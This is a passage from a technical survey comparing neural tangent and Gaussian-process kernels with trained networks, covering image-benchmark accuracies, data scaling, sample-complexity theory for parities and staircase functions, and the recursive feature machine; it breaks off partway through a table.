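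*Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory, for Bayesian networks whose width is comparable to the number of training examples. In a fully connected network, finite width mainly multiplies the kernel by a single number, and most of the difference in test error comes from variance. In a convolutional network, the correction has more structure, so the average prediction can also change substantially.

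The results for pooling fit this. The plain network was already ahead of its kernel, and averaging 64 such networks increased the lead to 7 points, so variance can't explain the difference.

The NTK was no better than the NNGP kernel. This is surprising, because the NTK describes a network in which every layer trains, while the NNGP kernel corresponds to training only the last layer. With pooling, the NTK scored 77.0% and the NNGP kernel scored 78.0%. The NNGP kernel also needs about half the memory and computation. Lee and colleagues recommend trying it first.

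### Learning rates, weight decay and shifted images

Whether the flattening network beat its kernel depended on how it was trained. It was 6 points behind with plain training and almost 11 points ahead with tuned training.

Large learning rates and weight decay both break the match with the kernel, and they cause much of the difference. According to earlier work that Lee and colleagues cite, a network with a large enough learning rate leaves the sharply curved region of the loss where it started and settles in a flatter one. In their experiments, a large learning rate raised the flattening network's accuracy by 5 points with standard weight scaling but added nothing with NTK scaling. Weight decay on its own usually added only a point or two. Combined with early stopping, it raised the accuracy of the flattening network with NTK scaling from 60.7% to 75.9%. Lee and colleagues list why this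 combination works so well as an open question.

Lee and colleagues did find one thing that networks gain by leaving the kernel regime. A convolutional layer uses the same filters everywhere, so shifting an image also shifts the layer's outputs. A flattening network gets no benefit from this in the infinite-width limit. When they tested finite networks on shifted images, the wide flattening network lost accuracy as fast as a fully connected one. A narrower version, with 128 channels and weight decay, lost accuracy much more slowly, evidently because it had learned to use the shared filters.

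Results from the pooling architecture also suggest that ordinary training does not follow the kernel. Lee and colleagues linearised a finite pooling network and trained it for more than 10 million steps, but it still fitted less than 90% of the training images and scored about 70% on the test set. The ordinary network had no such trouble fitting the training data. The linear problem is very badly conditioned, about 1,024 times worse than for the other two architectures, a factor equal to the number of pixels.

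### Whitening the images

The kernel results above use images with only basic scaling. Kernels do much better after zero-phase component analysis (ZCA) whitening, which rescales the images along their principal directions to make the variances more equal. A regularisation constant stops the procedure from magnifying the weakest directions, which are mostly noise. Whitening raised the pooling kernel's accuracy from 78.0% to 83.5%, within 1.5 points of a network trained on whitened images.

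Shankar and colleagues saw the same pattern with the five-layer Myrtle architecture in 2020. Whitening raised the kernel's accuracy from 77.7% to 85.8%, but the trained network's only from 87.8% to 89.8%. Spectral bias probably explains this, since the directions in which images vary most are often not the ones that identify an object. A network can reweight its inputs during training, but a kernel's inputs have to be reweighted beforehand. Whitening uses no labels, so the result still counts as a fixed kernel.

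### The Myrtle kernel and its network

Shankar and colleagues trained Myrtle networks of three depths and computed the matching kernels. With five, seven and ten layers, the kernels scored 85.8%, 86.6% and 87.5%, and the networks scored 89.8%, 90.2% and 91.2%. More accurate networks had more accurate kernels, but the kernel was about 4 points behind at every depth. Replacing the ReLU formula with the Gaussian one raised the ten-layer kernel to 88.2%. This result slightly favors the kernel because, according to Lee and colleagues, the Gaussian version matches no finite network and its developers tuned it on the CIFAR-10 test set. An ordinary Gaussian kernel applied directly to the pixels scored 57.4%.

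The size of the difference depends on the dataset. On MNIST digits, the five-layer kernel and network both scored 99.5%. On CIFAR-100, which has the same number of images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, the ten-layer Gaussian kernel scored 65.3% and the network 64.7%. Unstable training probably lowered the network's score, since adding batch normalisation raised it to 70.3%.

Evidence on images gives limited support to the common claim that kernels are better when data are scarce. On small subsets of CIFAR-10, the Myrtle kernel clearly beat a plain network of the same architecture, but the network did better once Shankar and colleagues added batch normalisation. *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025) reports that a network's tangent kernel performed about as well as the network up to roughly 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, then fell behind.

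### Scaling to millions of images

In 2023 Adlam and colleagues measured how neural kernels improve with far more data. They used CIFAR-5m, whose images come from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. Their largest training sets had 2 million images for a fully connected kernel, 5 million for a flattening convolutional kernel and 1.6 million for the ten-layer Myrtle kernel, which uses pooling.

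Beyond about a hundred training examples, the squared error fell as a power law, n^(−α), where n is the number of examples. This held over four to five orders of magnitude in n. The exponent α was larger for kernels with more image structure built in. Adlam and colleagues measured α on new CIFAR-5m images, on the real CIFAR-10 test set and on CIFAR-10.1, a newer and harder set of 2,000 test images.

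| Kernel | CIFAR-5m | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Convolutional, flattening | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Myrtle, pooling | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

On CIFAR-5m, ten times as much data reduces the squared error by 19% for the fully connected kernel and 26% for the Myrtle kernel. Halving the error takes about 2,200 times as much data with the fully connected kernel and about 200 times as much with the Myrtle kernel. The advantage of the better architecture therefore grows with the training set. Error falls more slowly with added data on the other two test sets because their images differ more from the synthetic training images.

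All of these exponents are small. The curves showed no sign of flattening, and Adlam and colleagues expect significant further improvement from more data. But with an exponent of 0.13, each tenfold increase in data removes only a quarter of the remaining squared error and makes the kernel matrix 100 times larger.

The Myrtle kernel, trained on 1.6 million synthetic images from CIFAR-5m, correctly classified 89.5% of new CIFAR-5m images and 89.1% of the real CIFAR-10 test images. A ResNet-18 (an 18-layer residual network) trained on CIFAR-5m scored 89.4% and 89.0%. This is the best result for a neural kernel against a network in these experiments, but the comparison is loose because the network has a different architecture and its scores come from the earlier study that created the dataset. ResNets usually reach about 95% on CIFAR-10 when trained on the real images with augmentation, so the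 synthetic data may have limited the accuracy of both methods.

### How much of the gap augmentation closes

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, such as mirror images or slightly shifted crops, with the same labels. A network can train on a new random alteration of each image on every pass through the data, with almost no extra computation. For a kernel method, each copy is another training example. Shankar and colleagues point out that 100 copies per image would make the kernel matrix 10,000 times larger and could make the linear system a million times slower to solve. They used only horizontal flips, which double the training set.

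Lee and colleagues got around the problem by fitting up to 50 separate kernel regressions to differently augmented versions of the training set and averaging their predictions. This method ignores the similarities between images in different versions. It raised the whitened flattening kernel's accuracy from 69.4% to 73.2%.

Adlam and colleagues instead put 20 versions of the training set, a million images, into a single regression. They applied one random operation to each copy, such as a change of contrast, colour or sharpness, followed by a random crop and flip. The flattening kernel now reached 81.3%, though some of the improvement may come from the stronger augmentation. A retuned version of the Myrtle kernel reached 91.2%, the highest published accuracy for a pure kernel method at the time.

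The table compares this with Shankar and colleagues' results for the ten-layer Myrtle architecture. The network's heavy augmentation consisted of flips, crops and cutout, which blanks out part of the image.

| Augmentation | Kernel, CIFAR-10 | Network, CIFAR-10 | Kernel, CIFAR-10.1 | Network, CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 91.2 | 75.1 | 79.9 |
| Flips | 89.8 | 93.4 | 78.3 | 84.8 |
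| Heavy | 91.2 | 96.0 | 79.4 | 89.8 |

The kernel without augmentation is 7.8 points behind the best network, which uses augmentation. Twentyfold augmentation of the kernel's training data narrows the gap to 4.8 points. When neither method uses augmentation, the gap is 3.0 points, because augmentation helps the network more than the kernel. On CIFAR-10.1, the gap grows from 4.8 points without augmentation to 10.4 when both methods use it.

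These comparisons are not perfectly matched. The 91.2% kernel used different settings from the 88.2% one, which may account for some of its improvement, and it did not use cutout. The network was also trained on many more than 20 versions of each image. A kernel with 200 copies of each image might be even more accurate, but its matrix would have 100 times as many entries, and nobody has computed one.

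Augmentation also reverses the result for fully connected networks, which kernels outperform on images only when neither uses augmentation. With a large learning rate, weight decay and augmentation, Lee and colleagues' fully connected network reached 69.4%. The best fully connected kernel with augmentation, from Adlam and colleagues, reached 64.1%. However, the kernel reached 69.9% on the CIFAR-10 test set with 2 million synthetic images, which suggests that it had too few distinct examples earlier.

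### Tiny ImageNet and the full ImageNet

Tiny ImageNet has 100,000 training images of 64 by 64 pixels, 500 for each of 200 classes. Adlam and colleagues' Myrtle kernel classified 44.7% of the test images correctly. They found very few published results for networks trained without augmentation, but in one 2022 study a ResNet-18 reached 43.1% and ConvMixer-16, a newer convolutional design, reached 45.4%. The kernel was therefore competitive with networks trained without augmentation, though results on CIFAR-10 suggest that augmentation would improve the networks' accuracy considerably.

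Shrinking the images from 64 by 64 pixels to 32 by 32 also lowered the scaling exponent from 0.06 to 0.04. Lower resolution makes a kernel much faster to compute, but the kernel improves more slowly with additional data.

The full ImageNet has 1.2 million training images, fewer than the largest training sets in the CIFAR-5m experiments. The number of examples is not the main obstacle. Abedsoltan, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Fast training of large kernel models with delayed projections*, describe EigenPro 4, a solver whose memory use and computation per training example grow only in proportion to the number of centres, provided that the kernel is quick to evaluate. For a neural kernel with pooling, the obstacles are these:

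- **Resolution.** At the usual 224 by 224 pixels, the 2,401-fold increase in computation raises the time per kernel entry from 0.6 milliseconds to about 1.4 seconds. The matrix has about 720 billion distinct entries, so computing it would take nearly 300 million GPU hours.
- **Classes.** Kernel regression fits a separate output for each class, so 1,000 classes mean solving for 1,000 sets of weights instead of 10.
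- **Augmentation.** Twenty copies of every image would multiply the size of the matrix by 400.

Simpler kernels can handle ImageNet, but they are far less accurate. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods* (2021) describes one with a single layer. The method whitens 2,048 random patches from the training images and records which of these patches are most similar to each patch of a new image. It averages these records over regions of the image and fits a linear classifier to the averages. The kernel is the inner product of two images' averages.

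This method reached 33.2% accuracy on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels and 36.0% at 128 by 128. The correct label was among its top five predictions 57.6% of the time, compared with about 85% for the network that won the 2012 competition. On CIFAR-10, a version with 60,000 patches scored 86.9%, close to the five-layer Myrtle kernel. Replacing the patches with random noise reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy by about 8 percentage points, but training the patches instead of sampling them from the data made almost no difference in this shallow model.

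### Results since 2023

The 91.2% from 2023 still appears to be the CIFAR-10 record for a fixed kernel. *Stochastic Kernel Regularisation Improves Generalisation in Deep Kernel Machines* (Milsom, Anson and Aitchison, October 2024) cites it as the best result for infinitely wide networks. The paper reports 94.5% for its own deep kernel machine, which learns its representation, and around 95% for ordinary ResNets.

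Networks have meanwhile moved beyond training from scratch on these small datasets. Google's Vision Transformer, pretrained on about 300 million labelled photographs, reached 99.5% on CIFAR-10 in 2020, and by 2022 a transformer pretrained on ImageNet had passed 91% on Tiny ImageNet. Fixed kernels are far from the accuracy that people now expect on these benchmarks. But the networks used a great deal of extra data, so their results don't show how the same architectures would perform as kernels.

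Computing a neural kernel can also now take far longer than training a network. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) describes a network that trains to that accuracy in 3.29 seconds. Milsom and colleagues report that computing the ten-layer Myrtle kernel for CIFAR-10 with the Neural Tangents library takes 508 GPU hours, more than 500,000 times as long, although the hardware may differ.

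Some recent work on images applies kernels to the features of a pretrained network instead of to pixels. *Differentiable Kernel Ridge Regression for Deep Learning Pipelines* (2026) uses kernel predictors for CIFAR-10 on features from VGG-19, a convolutional network, or from a vision transformer. The predictors usually worked best with the network's top one or two blocks removed, probably because those layers are too specialised to the network's own classifier. Although the kernel is fixed, it compares features that the network has learned.

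## Tasks on which networks provably need less data

On images, the gap between a kernel and the matching network depended on the architecture, preprocessing and augmentation. Artificial target functions allow a cleaner comparison because theorists can prove how many examples each method needs to learn them. Most of these targets depend on only a few directions of a high-dimensional input. A single-index target has the form f(x) = g(u·x) for one unknown direction u, and a multi-index target depends on the projections of x onto several unknown directions.

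### Why a fixed kernel needs so many examples

Suppose each input consists of 100 values, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the target is the product z₁z₂z₃ of three of them, called a parity of three coordinates. The learner does not know which three values are multiplied, so there are 100 × 99 × 98/6 = 161,700 possible targets.

A kernel method's prediction is a weighted sum of the n functions k(x₁, x), …, k(xₙ, x), and the labels affect only the weights. Every prediction the method could make therefore lies in one n-dimensional space of functions. The 161,700 parities are all at right angles to each other, and each has mean square 1. When they are projected onto an n-dimensional space, the squared lengths of the projections add up to at most n. On average, then, the space captures at most a fraction n/161,700 of a parity, and

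average test error ≥ 1 − n/161,700,

where predicting zero everywhere gives an error of 1. With 10,000 examples the error is at least 0.94. Reducing it to 0.1 takes at least 145,530 examples.

Far fewer examples are enough to identify the right triple. Each noise-free label rules out about half of the remaining wrong triples, so 25 random examples rule out all of them more than 99% of the time. A program could find the right triple by checking all 161,700 against those examples.

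In *The merged-staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) proved a more general lower bound that also covers targets that partly overlap. It holds for every kernel and every training loss, as long as the penalty is the squared norm of the weights. It also holds for random features, where both the number of examples and the number of features must exceed the bound. For parities of p coordinates out of d, there are about dᵖ/p! possible targets, so a kernel needs on the order of dᵖ examples. In *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023), they extended this to Gaussian inputs and polynomials of degree p in a few unknown directions. The number of examples needed grows at the same rate as for rotation-invariant kernels on the sphere, but this result applies to any kernel.

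Since the bound is an average over all possible targets, a kernel can still do well on one of them. Someone who knew which three coordinates mattered could add their product, z₁z₂z₃, to the features and learn that target from a few examples. The bound also doesn't apply to kernels that adapt to the labels.

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, cite earlier proofs about a target that is a single neuron, σ(u·x). A network with one hidden unit learns it from about d log d examples, where d is the input dimension. The corresponding kernel's error stays above a fixed level even if the number of examples grows as a power of d, however large the power.

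### How gradient descent finds a hidden direction

Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, analysed how an ordinary two-layer ReLU network can do better. The inputs are Gaussian, and the target is a polynomial of degree p that depends on r unknown directions. The network starts with random hidden weights, arranged so that its output is zero. Training has three stages:

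1. Subtract the best constant and linear fit from the targets.
2. Take one large gradient step on the hidden weights, with just enough weight decay to cancel their random starting values.
3. Draw new random bias terms and fit the output weights with a ridge penalty.

The second stage finds the relevant directions. For a hidden unit with weights w, the gradient is proportional to the average of f(x)·x over the inputs that activate the unit. With Gaussian inputs this average equals

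Hw/√(2π) + smaller terms,

where H is the target's matrix of second derivatives, averaged over the inputs. For a single-index target g(u·x), H is c·uuᵀ, where c is the average of g″. Then Hw = c(u·w)u, which is a multiple of u whatever w was. After one step, the weights of every hidden unit point approximately along u or −u. The third stage is then a regression on fixed random features, much like a kernel method, but in one dimension instead of d.

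A random w has little overlap with u, so the signal Hw has a length of only about 1/√d. The gradient is an average of n random vectors of length about √d, so its sampling error is about √(d/n). The signal exceeds this error once n, the number of examples, is larger than about d².

The network needs on the order of d²r + d·rᵖ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. With d = 100, r = 2 and p = 6, this comes to 26,400, while a fixed kernel has to handle about 1.6 billion independent polynomials of degree 6. Both figures leave out constants. If the third stage uses fresh examples, the second term falls to rᵖ.

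Damian and colleagues tested this with only 10 input variables, on a target that was half quadratic and half quartic by variance. The random-feature and linearised-network regressions learned only the quadratic half, which left an error of 0.5. The trained network's error dropped from 1 to almost 0 without levelling off at 0.5, because the network learned the direction from the quadratic part and could then fit any function of it.

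The learned direction is also useful for other targets. In a second experiment, the network was trained on a mixture of a quadratic and a cubic, then only its output weights were refitted on the cubic alone. With 100 or more examples in the first phase, a few examples of the cubic were enough to make progress. With 10 or fewer in the first phase, the network needed about 1,000 examples of the cubic, as a kernel would.

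The theorem requires H to have rank r, so that the average second derivatives reveal every relevant direction. The cubic z³ − 3z fails this condition because its second derivative, 6z, averages to zero, so the leading term of the first gradient step vanishes. For targets of this type with degree p, Damian and colleagues estimate that gradient descent needs at least about d^(p/2) examples. This estimate is heuristic because it treats random sampling errors as if an adversary had chosen them.

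### The staircase property

For inputs of +1s and −1s, Abbe and colleagues worked out which functions of a few unknown coordinates a two-layer network can learn from a number of examples proportional to d. Consider the targets

h₁ = z₁z₂z₃ and h₂ = z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃.

A fixed kernel needs on the order of d³ examples to learn either h₁ or h₂. In the mean-field scaling, which lets features change, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) learns h₂ but not h₁ from on the order of d examples.

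To see why, take a hidden unit σ(w·x) whose weights on the relevant coordinates start near zero. Early in training, the gradient for the weight wᵢ is proportional to the average of

target × zᵢ × σ′(w·x).

At first σ′ is almost constant, so the average is zero unless the target contains zᵢ on its own. The only such term in h₂ is z₁, so w₁ grows. The factor σ′(w·x) then includes a part proportional to w₁z₁. The product of this part, z₂ and the target's term z₁z₂ is proportional to w₁ and does not average to zero, so w₂ grows too. Then σ′ includes a part proportional to w₁w₂z₁z₂, which lets the term z₁z₂z₃ increase w₃. With h₁, each of the three weights can grow only if the other two are already large, so all of them stay near zero.

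A target has the merged-staircase property if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new coordinate. The function z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ has the property, but z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ does not, because its second term adds two coordinates. Abbe and colleagues proved that the property is necessary for learning from order d examples, and sufficient for almost every choice of coefficients. One exception is z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₄. Swapping coordinates 1 and 2 and also 3 and 4 leaves this function unchanged, so the weights on 1 and 2 stay equal, as do those on 3 and 4, and the network gives z₁z₃ and z₂z₃ the same coefficient.

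The general proof of sufficiency assumes a setup that differs considerably from practice. The two layers are trained one after the other, and the activation function behaves like a polynomial of degree 2^(8P), where P is the number of relevant coordinates. For P = 3, the degree is about 17 million. A plain staircase such as h₂ needs only a smooth activation function whose first few derivatives at zero are nonzero. In a simulation with 100 inputs and 100 hidden units, SGD learned the four terms of a longer staircase in order of increasing degree.

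### Parities without a staircase

Abbe and colleagues (2023) study targets whose terms add several coordinates at once. They define a target's leap as the largest number of new coordinates that any term adds, when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. They conjecture that, for inputs with d coordinates, SGD needs about d steps if the leap is 1 and about d^(leap − 1) steps if it is at least 2. Each step uses a new example, so the number of steps is also the number of examples.

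| Target | Leap | Fixed kernel | SGD on a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ | 6 | d⁶ | d⁵ |
| z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ | 3 | d⁶ | d² |
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + … + z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ | 1 | d⁶ | d |

On a pure parity, the network's advantage over the kernel is roughly a factor of d. For three coordinates out of 100, the conjecture implies that the network needs on the order of 10,000 examples, while the kernel needs at least 145,530 for an error of 0.1. The conjecture omits constants and logarithms, so the real difference might be smaller. Both numbers are far larger than the 25 examples that identify the right triple. Reusing examples may help. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that d^(leap/2) examples would then be enough when the leap is at least 2, which is about 1,000 in this case.

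The kernel column is a theorem. The paper proves the corresponding result for two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs and targets whose terms are nested inside each other, using a modified SGD that trains the layers separately and limits the size of the weights. An experiment with ordinary SGD used a target with 100 inputs and terms of degree 1, 5, 9 and 14. The error plateaued before the network learned each term, then dropped suddenly. The last term, which adds five coordinates, took roughly d⁴ steps to learn.

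Even the distribution of the starting weights can matter. Abbe and colleagues cite a proof that a network can efficiently learn the parity of all d coordinates if its weights start as random +1s and −1s, but it may not be able to if they are drawn from a Gaussian.

### Targets with many hidden directions

All these targets depend on a fixed number of directions as d grows. In *Statistical physics of deep learning*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) studied a richer target, a network with random weights and a width proportional to d. The training set has on the order of d² examples, about as many as the network has weights. They calculated the lowest error any method can reach, which is the error of a Bayesian network with the same architecture as the target.

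Once the amount of data passes a threshold, the hidden units of this optimal network abruptly align with individual hidden units of the target, which lowers the error below that of the best kernel. In deeper networks, the alignment spreads from the first layer to the later ones. In an experiment with 150 inputs and 75 hidden units, a Bayesian network with about 11,000 weights clearly outperformed a regression on about 34,000 random features.

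However, the sampling algorithm in that experiment started close to the target's weights, so the result is the best achievable error, which normal training may not reach. Barbier and colleagues found that training algorithms can get stuck in worse solutions whose units have not aligned. Whether this happens depends partly on whether the target's output weights take only discrete values.

### Hierarchical targets

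A network with one hidden layer is enough for single-index targets and staircases, so they do not explain why depth helps. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, introduced the random hierarchy model for this purpose. It generates inputs from labels, somewhat as a grammar generates sentences:

1. Choose one of n_c class labels.
2. Replace the label with a group of s symbols, picked at random from m equivalent groups ("synonyms") that belong to that label.
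3. Replace each symbol in the same way with s lower-level symbols, and repeat until there have been L rounds of replacement.

The replacement rules are chosen at random for each task and then fixed, and no group can replace two different symbols. The final input has d = sᴸ symbols, and the learner sees only these and the label.

Take s = 2, L = 3 and eight of everything else: classes, symbols at each level and synonyms per symbol. Each input is then a string of eight symbols, and there are 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep convolutional networks learn such tasks from about

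n_c·mᴸ

examples, which here is 8 × 8³ = 4,096. Two-layer fully connected networks needed a fixed fraction of all the possible inputs, though that experiment used strings of only four symbols. Deep networks also needed exponentially many examples if they trained lazily, even when their layers matched the hierarchy. An architecture with the right structure is therefore not enough if its features stay fixed.

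The formula comes from a counting argument. Synonyms have the same statistical relationship with the label, so a learner can recognise them by counting how often each group occurs with each class. These frequencies differ between non-synonymous groups by a relative amount of about √(mv/mᴸ), where v is the number of symbols at each level. With P training examples, each combination of a group and a class occurs about P/(n_c·mv) times, so the relative sampling error is about √(n_c·mv/P). The sampling error equals the difference between groups when P = n_c·mᴸ. At about this number of examples, the networks' second layer stopped responding to swaps between synonyms, and test error fell.

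When Cagnetta and colleagues chose rules that removed these correlations between groups and labels, deep convolutional networks also failed. In some cases their accuracy was close to guessing even after training on more than 90% of possible inputs. Parity is a special case of these uncorrelated tasks. As with staircases, gradient descent depends on simple parts of the input giving some information about the label.

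For real images, the formula gives a rough estimate that learning CIFAR-10 takes about 1,000 to 30,000 examples, assuming 10 classes, three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms per symbol. This is the right order of magnitude for modern networks, but the number of synonyms is a guess, and the estimate grows with its cube.

Cagnetta and colleagues relied mostly on experiments and approximate calculations. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* that a deep convolutional network can learn the model from roughly mᴸ examples. They train the network one layer at a time, starting nearest the input. Each layer predicts the label from a single group of s symbols. The best such prediction is a list of class probabilities, which is the same for all synonyms, so the next layer can use these lists in place of the hidden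 higher-level symbols.

Each layer in this proof is a ridge regression on random features that approximate a fixed Gaussian kernel. This approximation is sufficient at every level if it compares the representations learned by the layer below. A single kernel applied to the whole input has no learned representations to compare.

The proof assumes that the network's layout matches the hierarchy, that no group is too rare, and that non-synonyms differ enough in their class probabilities. Ren and colleagues checked the last two conditions for random rules, in a limit where the number of synonyms grows slowly with the length of the input. Only heuristic arguments and experiments so far support the claim that shallow networks need exponentially many examples. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) proves that residual networks trained layer by layer with SGD can learn another broad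 class of hierarchical targets.

### Inputs with a few strong directions

The lower bounds assume that the inputs vary equally in every direction. The 2020 paper by Ghorbani and colleagues relaxes this with a model in which d₀ of the d directions have a variance of r² and the others have a variance of 1. The target depends only on the d₀ strong directions. They proved that kernel ridge regression then behaves as if the input had an effective dimension of

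d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²),

so that learning a polynomial of degree p takes on the order of d_effᵖ examples. Their simulations used d = 1,024 and d₀ = 16. For a cubic target in that setting, the orders of magnitude are as follows.

| Variance of strong directions | Effective dimension | Examples for a cubic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1.1 billion |
| 8 | 128 | 2.1 million |
| 64 | 16 | 4,096 |

In the last row, the kernel does as well as it would if it were given the 16 directions that matter, so a network would gain little by learning them.

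Ghorbani and colleagues also proved that a network does not need more hidden units when the strong directions become weaker, whereas random features and linearised networks do. The theorem covers what a network can represent, not whether training finds the right weights. In their simulations, trained networks had a much lower test error than the kernel. The networks' error also rose as the strong directions weakened, but more slowly than the kernel's.

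Experiments on real images tested whether altering the data would widen the accuracy gap between kernels and networks. Most of the variance in an image is in its low frequencies, the broad patches of light and dark, which also carry much of the information about the label. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of 60,000 small pictures of clothing, kernels and two-layer networks had similar accuracy at first. Adding noise to the high frequencies spread the variance more evenly across frequencies, and the kernels' accuracy fell much faster than the network's. Replacing the low frequencies with random noise of the same variance had a similar effect, because the label then depended on directions in which the images varied little. The same happened on CIFAR-10 with a five-layer Myrtle network and its tangent kernel.

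As with the power-law data described earlier, inputs that vary mostly along a few directions help a kernel only if the labels depend on those directions. A kernel's good result on one dataset is therefore little evidence of how it will perform on another where the labels depend on directions in which the inputs vary little.

### When learning features makes predictions worse

In 2020 Mario Geiger and colleagues compared lazy training with feature learning by changing the scale of a network's output. On several image datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, fully connected networks generally predicted better with lazy training. Convolutional networks did better with feature learning.

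In 2022, Leonardo Petrini and colleagues proposed an explanation for why fully connected networks that learn features can be less accurate on images than lazy ones. Feature learning tends to concentrate the hidden units on a few directions. This is ideal for a single-index target, but if the target varies smoothly in many directions, a few units give a rougher fit than an average over many. For random smooth functions on a sphere, they calculated that methods with fixed features have lower test error, even in high dimensions. Image labels are smooth in a related sense, since bending a picture slightly rarely changes what it shows. The networks that learned features responded more strongly to such deformations than the lazy ones did, and Petrini and colleagues consider this a plausible cause of their lower accuracy.

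Random variation between training runs also contributes, and it accounted for most of the fully connected network's disadvantage in the experiments by Lee and colleagues. The two explanations are compatible, because the random starting weights could easily influence which few directions a fit relies on.

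## Kernels that learn features

A fixed kernel needs so many examples for a target such as x₁x₂x₃ because the labels don't affect which input variables it compares. Several methods instead use the labels to choose the kernel. The simplest alternates between ordinary kernel ridge regression and rescaling the inputs. Others put a neural network inside the kernel, or learn a separate kernel matrix for each layer of a deep model.

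### The recursive feature machine

After a kernel method has fitted a function, the slopes of that function indicate which inputs influence the predictions. The recursive feature machine (RFM) uses these slopes to rescale the inputs, then fits again. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, which *Science* published in 2024. The slopes enter through the average gradient outer product (AGOP),

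G = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ.

Here ∇f(xᵢ) is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the input, whereas the tangent kernel uses gradients with respect to the weights. If the input has d coordinates, G is a d by d matrix whose j-th diagonal entry is the average squared derivative with respect to coordinate j. For any unit vector z, zᵀGz is the average squared slope along z, so the predictor changes most along the eigenvectors of G with the largest eigenvalues.

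The algorithm is short:

1. Fit kernel ridge regression to the training data.
2. Compute G from the fitted function.
3. Raise G to a power c, which means raising each eigenvalue to that power and keeping the eigenvectors.
4. Multiply every original input by the resulting matrix.
5. Repeat from step 1 with the transformed inputs.

*xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) reports that users typically run at most ten rounds, with c = 1/4 or 1/2, and keep the round that predicts best on validation data. Because G contains squared slopes, c = 1/2 stretches each direction in proportion to its typical slope, while c = 1/4 makes the stretching less uneven. The regression commonly uses the Laplace kernel.

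Shrinking an input brings points that differ only in that input closer together, so the kernel treats them as nearly identical. Tuning a separate length scale for each input has a similar effect, but it can only rescale the original axes. The off-diagonal entries of G also let the RFM pick out a combination such as x₁ + x₂. Radhakrishnan and colleagues cite earlier statistical methods that also estimate a function's gradient to find its relevant directions, including one that alternates between the two steps as the RFM does.

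### Two updates on a small example

In this example, each of ten inputs is +1 or −1 at random and the target is y = x₁x₂, so eight inputs are irrelevant. The kernel is (x·x′)², with no ridge and c = 1/4. To keep the arithmetic simple, we use only the diagonal of G and draw 30 new examples for each fit. The learning-curve formulas of Simon and colleagues give approximate average results.

On these inputs, the fitted function is a constant plus a weighted sum of the 45 products xᵢxⱼ. All 45 have the same eigenvalue at first, and 30 examples are too few to tell them apart. In the first fit, the coefficient on x₁x₂ averages 0.65, and each of the other products has a spurious coefficient of about 0.07.

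The derivative of 0.65x₁x₂ with respect to x₁ is 0.65x₂, which has mean square 0.42. The spurious products involving x₁ raise the AGOP entry for x₁ to 0.46. An irrelevant input such as x₃ appears only in nine spurious products, so its entry is about 0.045. The entries differ by a factor of 10, and the fourth root of 10 is 1.8, so the first update makes x₁ and x₂ 1.8 times as large relative to the other inputs.

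| Fit | Relative scale of x₁ and x₂ | Coefficient of x₁x₂ | AGOP entry, x₁ or x₂ | AGOP entry, irrelevant input | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 1 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.045 | 0.36 |
| After one update | 1.8 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.002 | 0.017 |
| After two updates | 4.6 | 0.997 | 0.99 | 0.000003 | 0.00003 |

The first fit leaves 36% of the target's variance unexplained, but its slopes separate the relevant inputs from the irrelevant ones. The update increases the eigenvalue of x₁x₂ by a factor of about 10 relative to that of a product of two irrelevant inputs, so the next fit puts much less weight on spurious products. With too few examples, chance differences between the slopes would be as large as the real ones, and the updates could magnify the wrong inputs.

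### What reweighted kernels can provably learn

In *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions*, Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2025) proved that slopes can reveal the relevant inputs in this way more generally. Their algorithm is an RFM that uses only the diagonal of the AGOP, draws new examples in every round, keeps the sum of the weights fixed, and adds a small constant to each weight so that no input disappears too early. For random inputs of +1s and −1s, they proved that kernel ridge regression accurately estimates the average squared derivatives of the target's low-degree part, even if its predictions are poor.

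One experiment used 500 input variables and the target x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, with a little noise. About 270 examples per round were enough to find all four relevant variables. The slopes of the first fit reveal only x₁ and x₂. Once their weights are large, the kernel penalises x₁x₂x₃ only slightly more than x₃ alone, so the next slopes reveal x₃ and later ones reveal x₄. Gradient descent on a neural network learns the terms of such staircase functions in the same order.

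Their main theorem is that slightly more than d^(leap − 1/2) examples per round are enough, with a number of rounds that does not grow with d. The leap is the largest number of new inputs that any term of the target adds. The table adds this result to the earlier comparison.

| Target | Leap | Fixed kernel | Reweighted kernel | SGD on a network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ | 6 | d⁶ | d^5.5 | d⁵ |
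| z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ | 3 | d⁶ | d^2.5 | d² |
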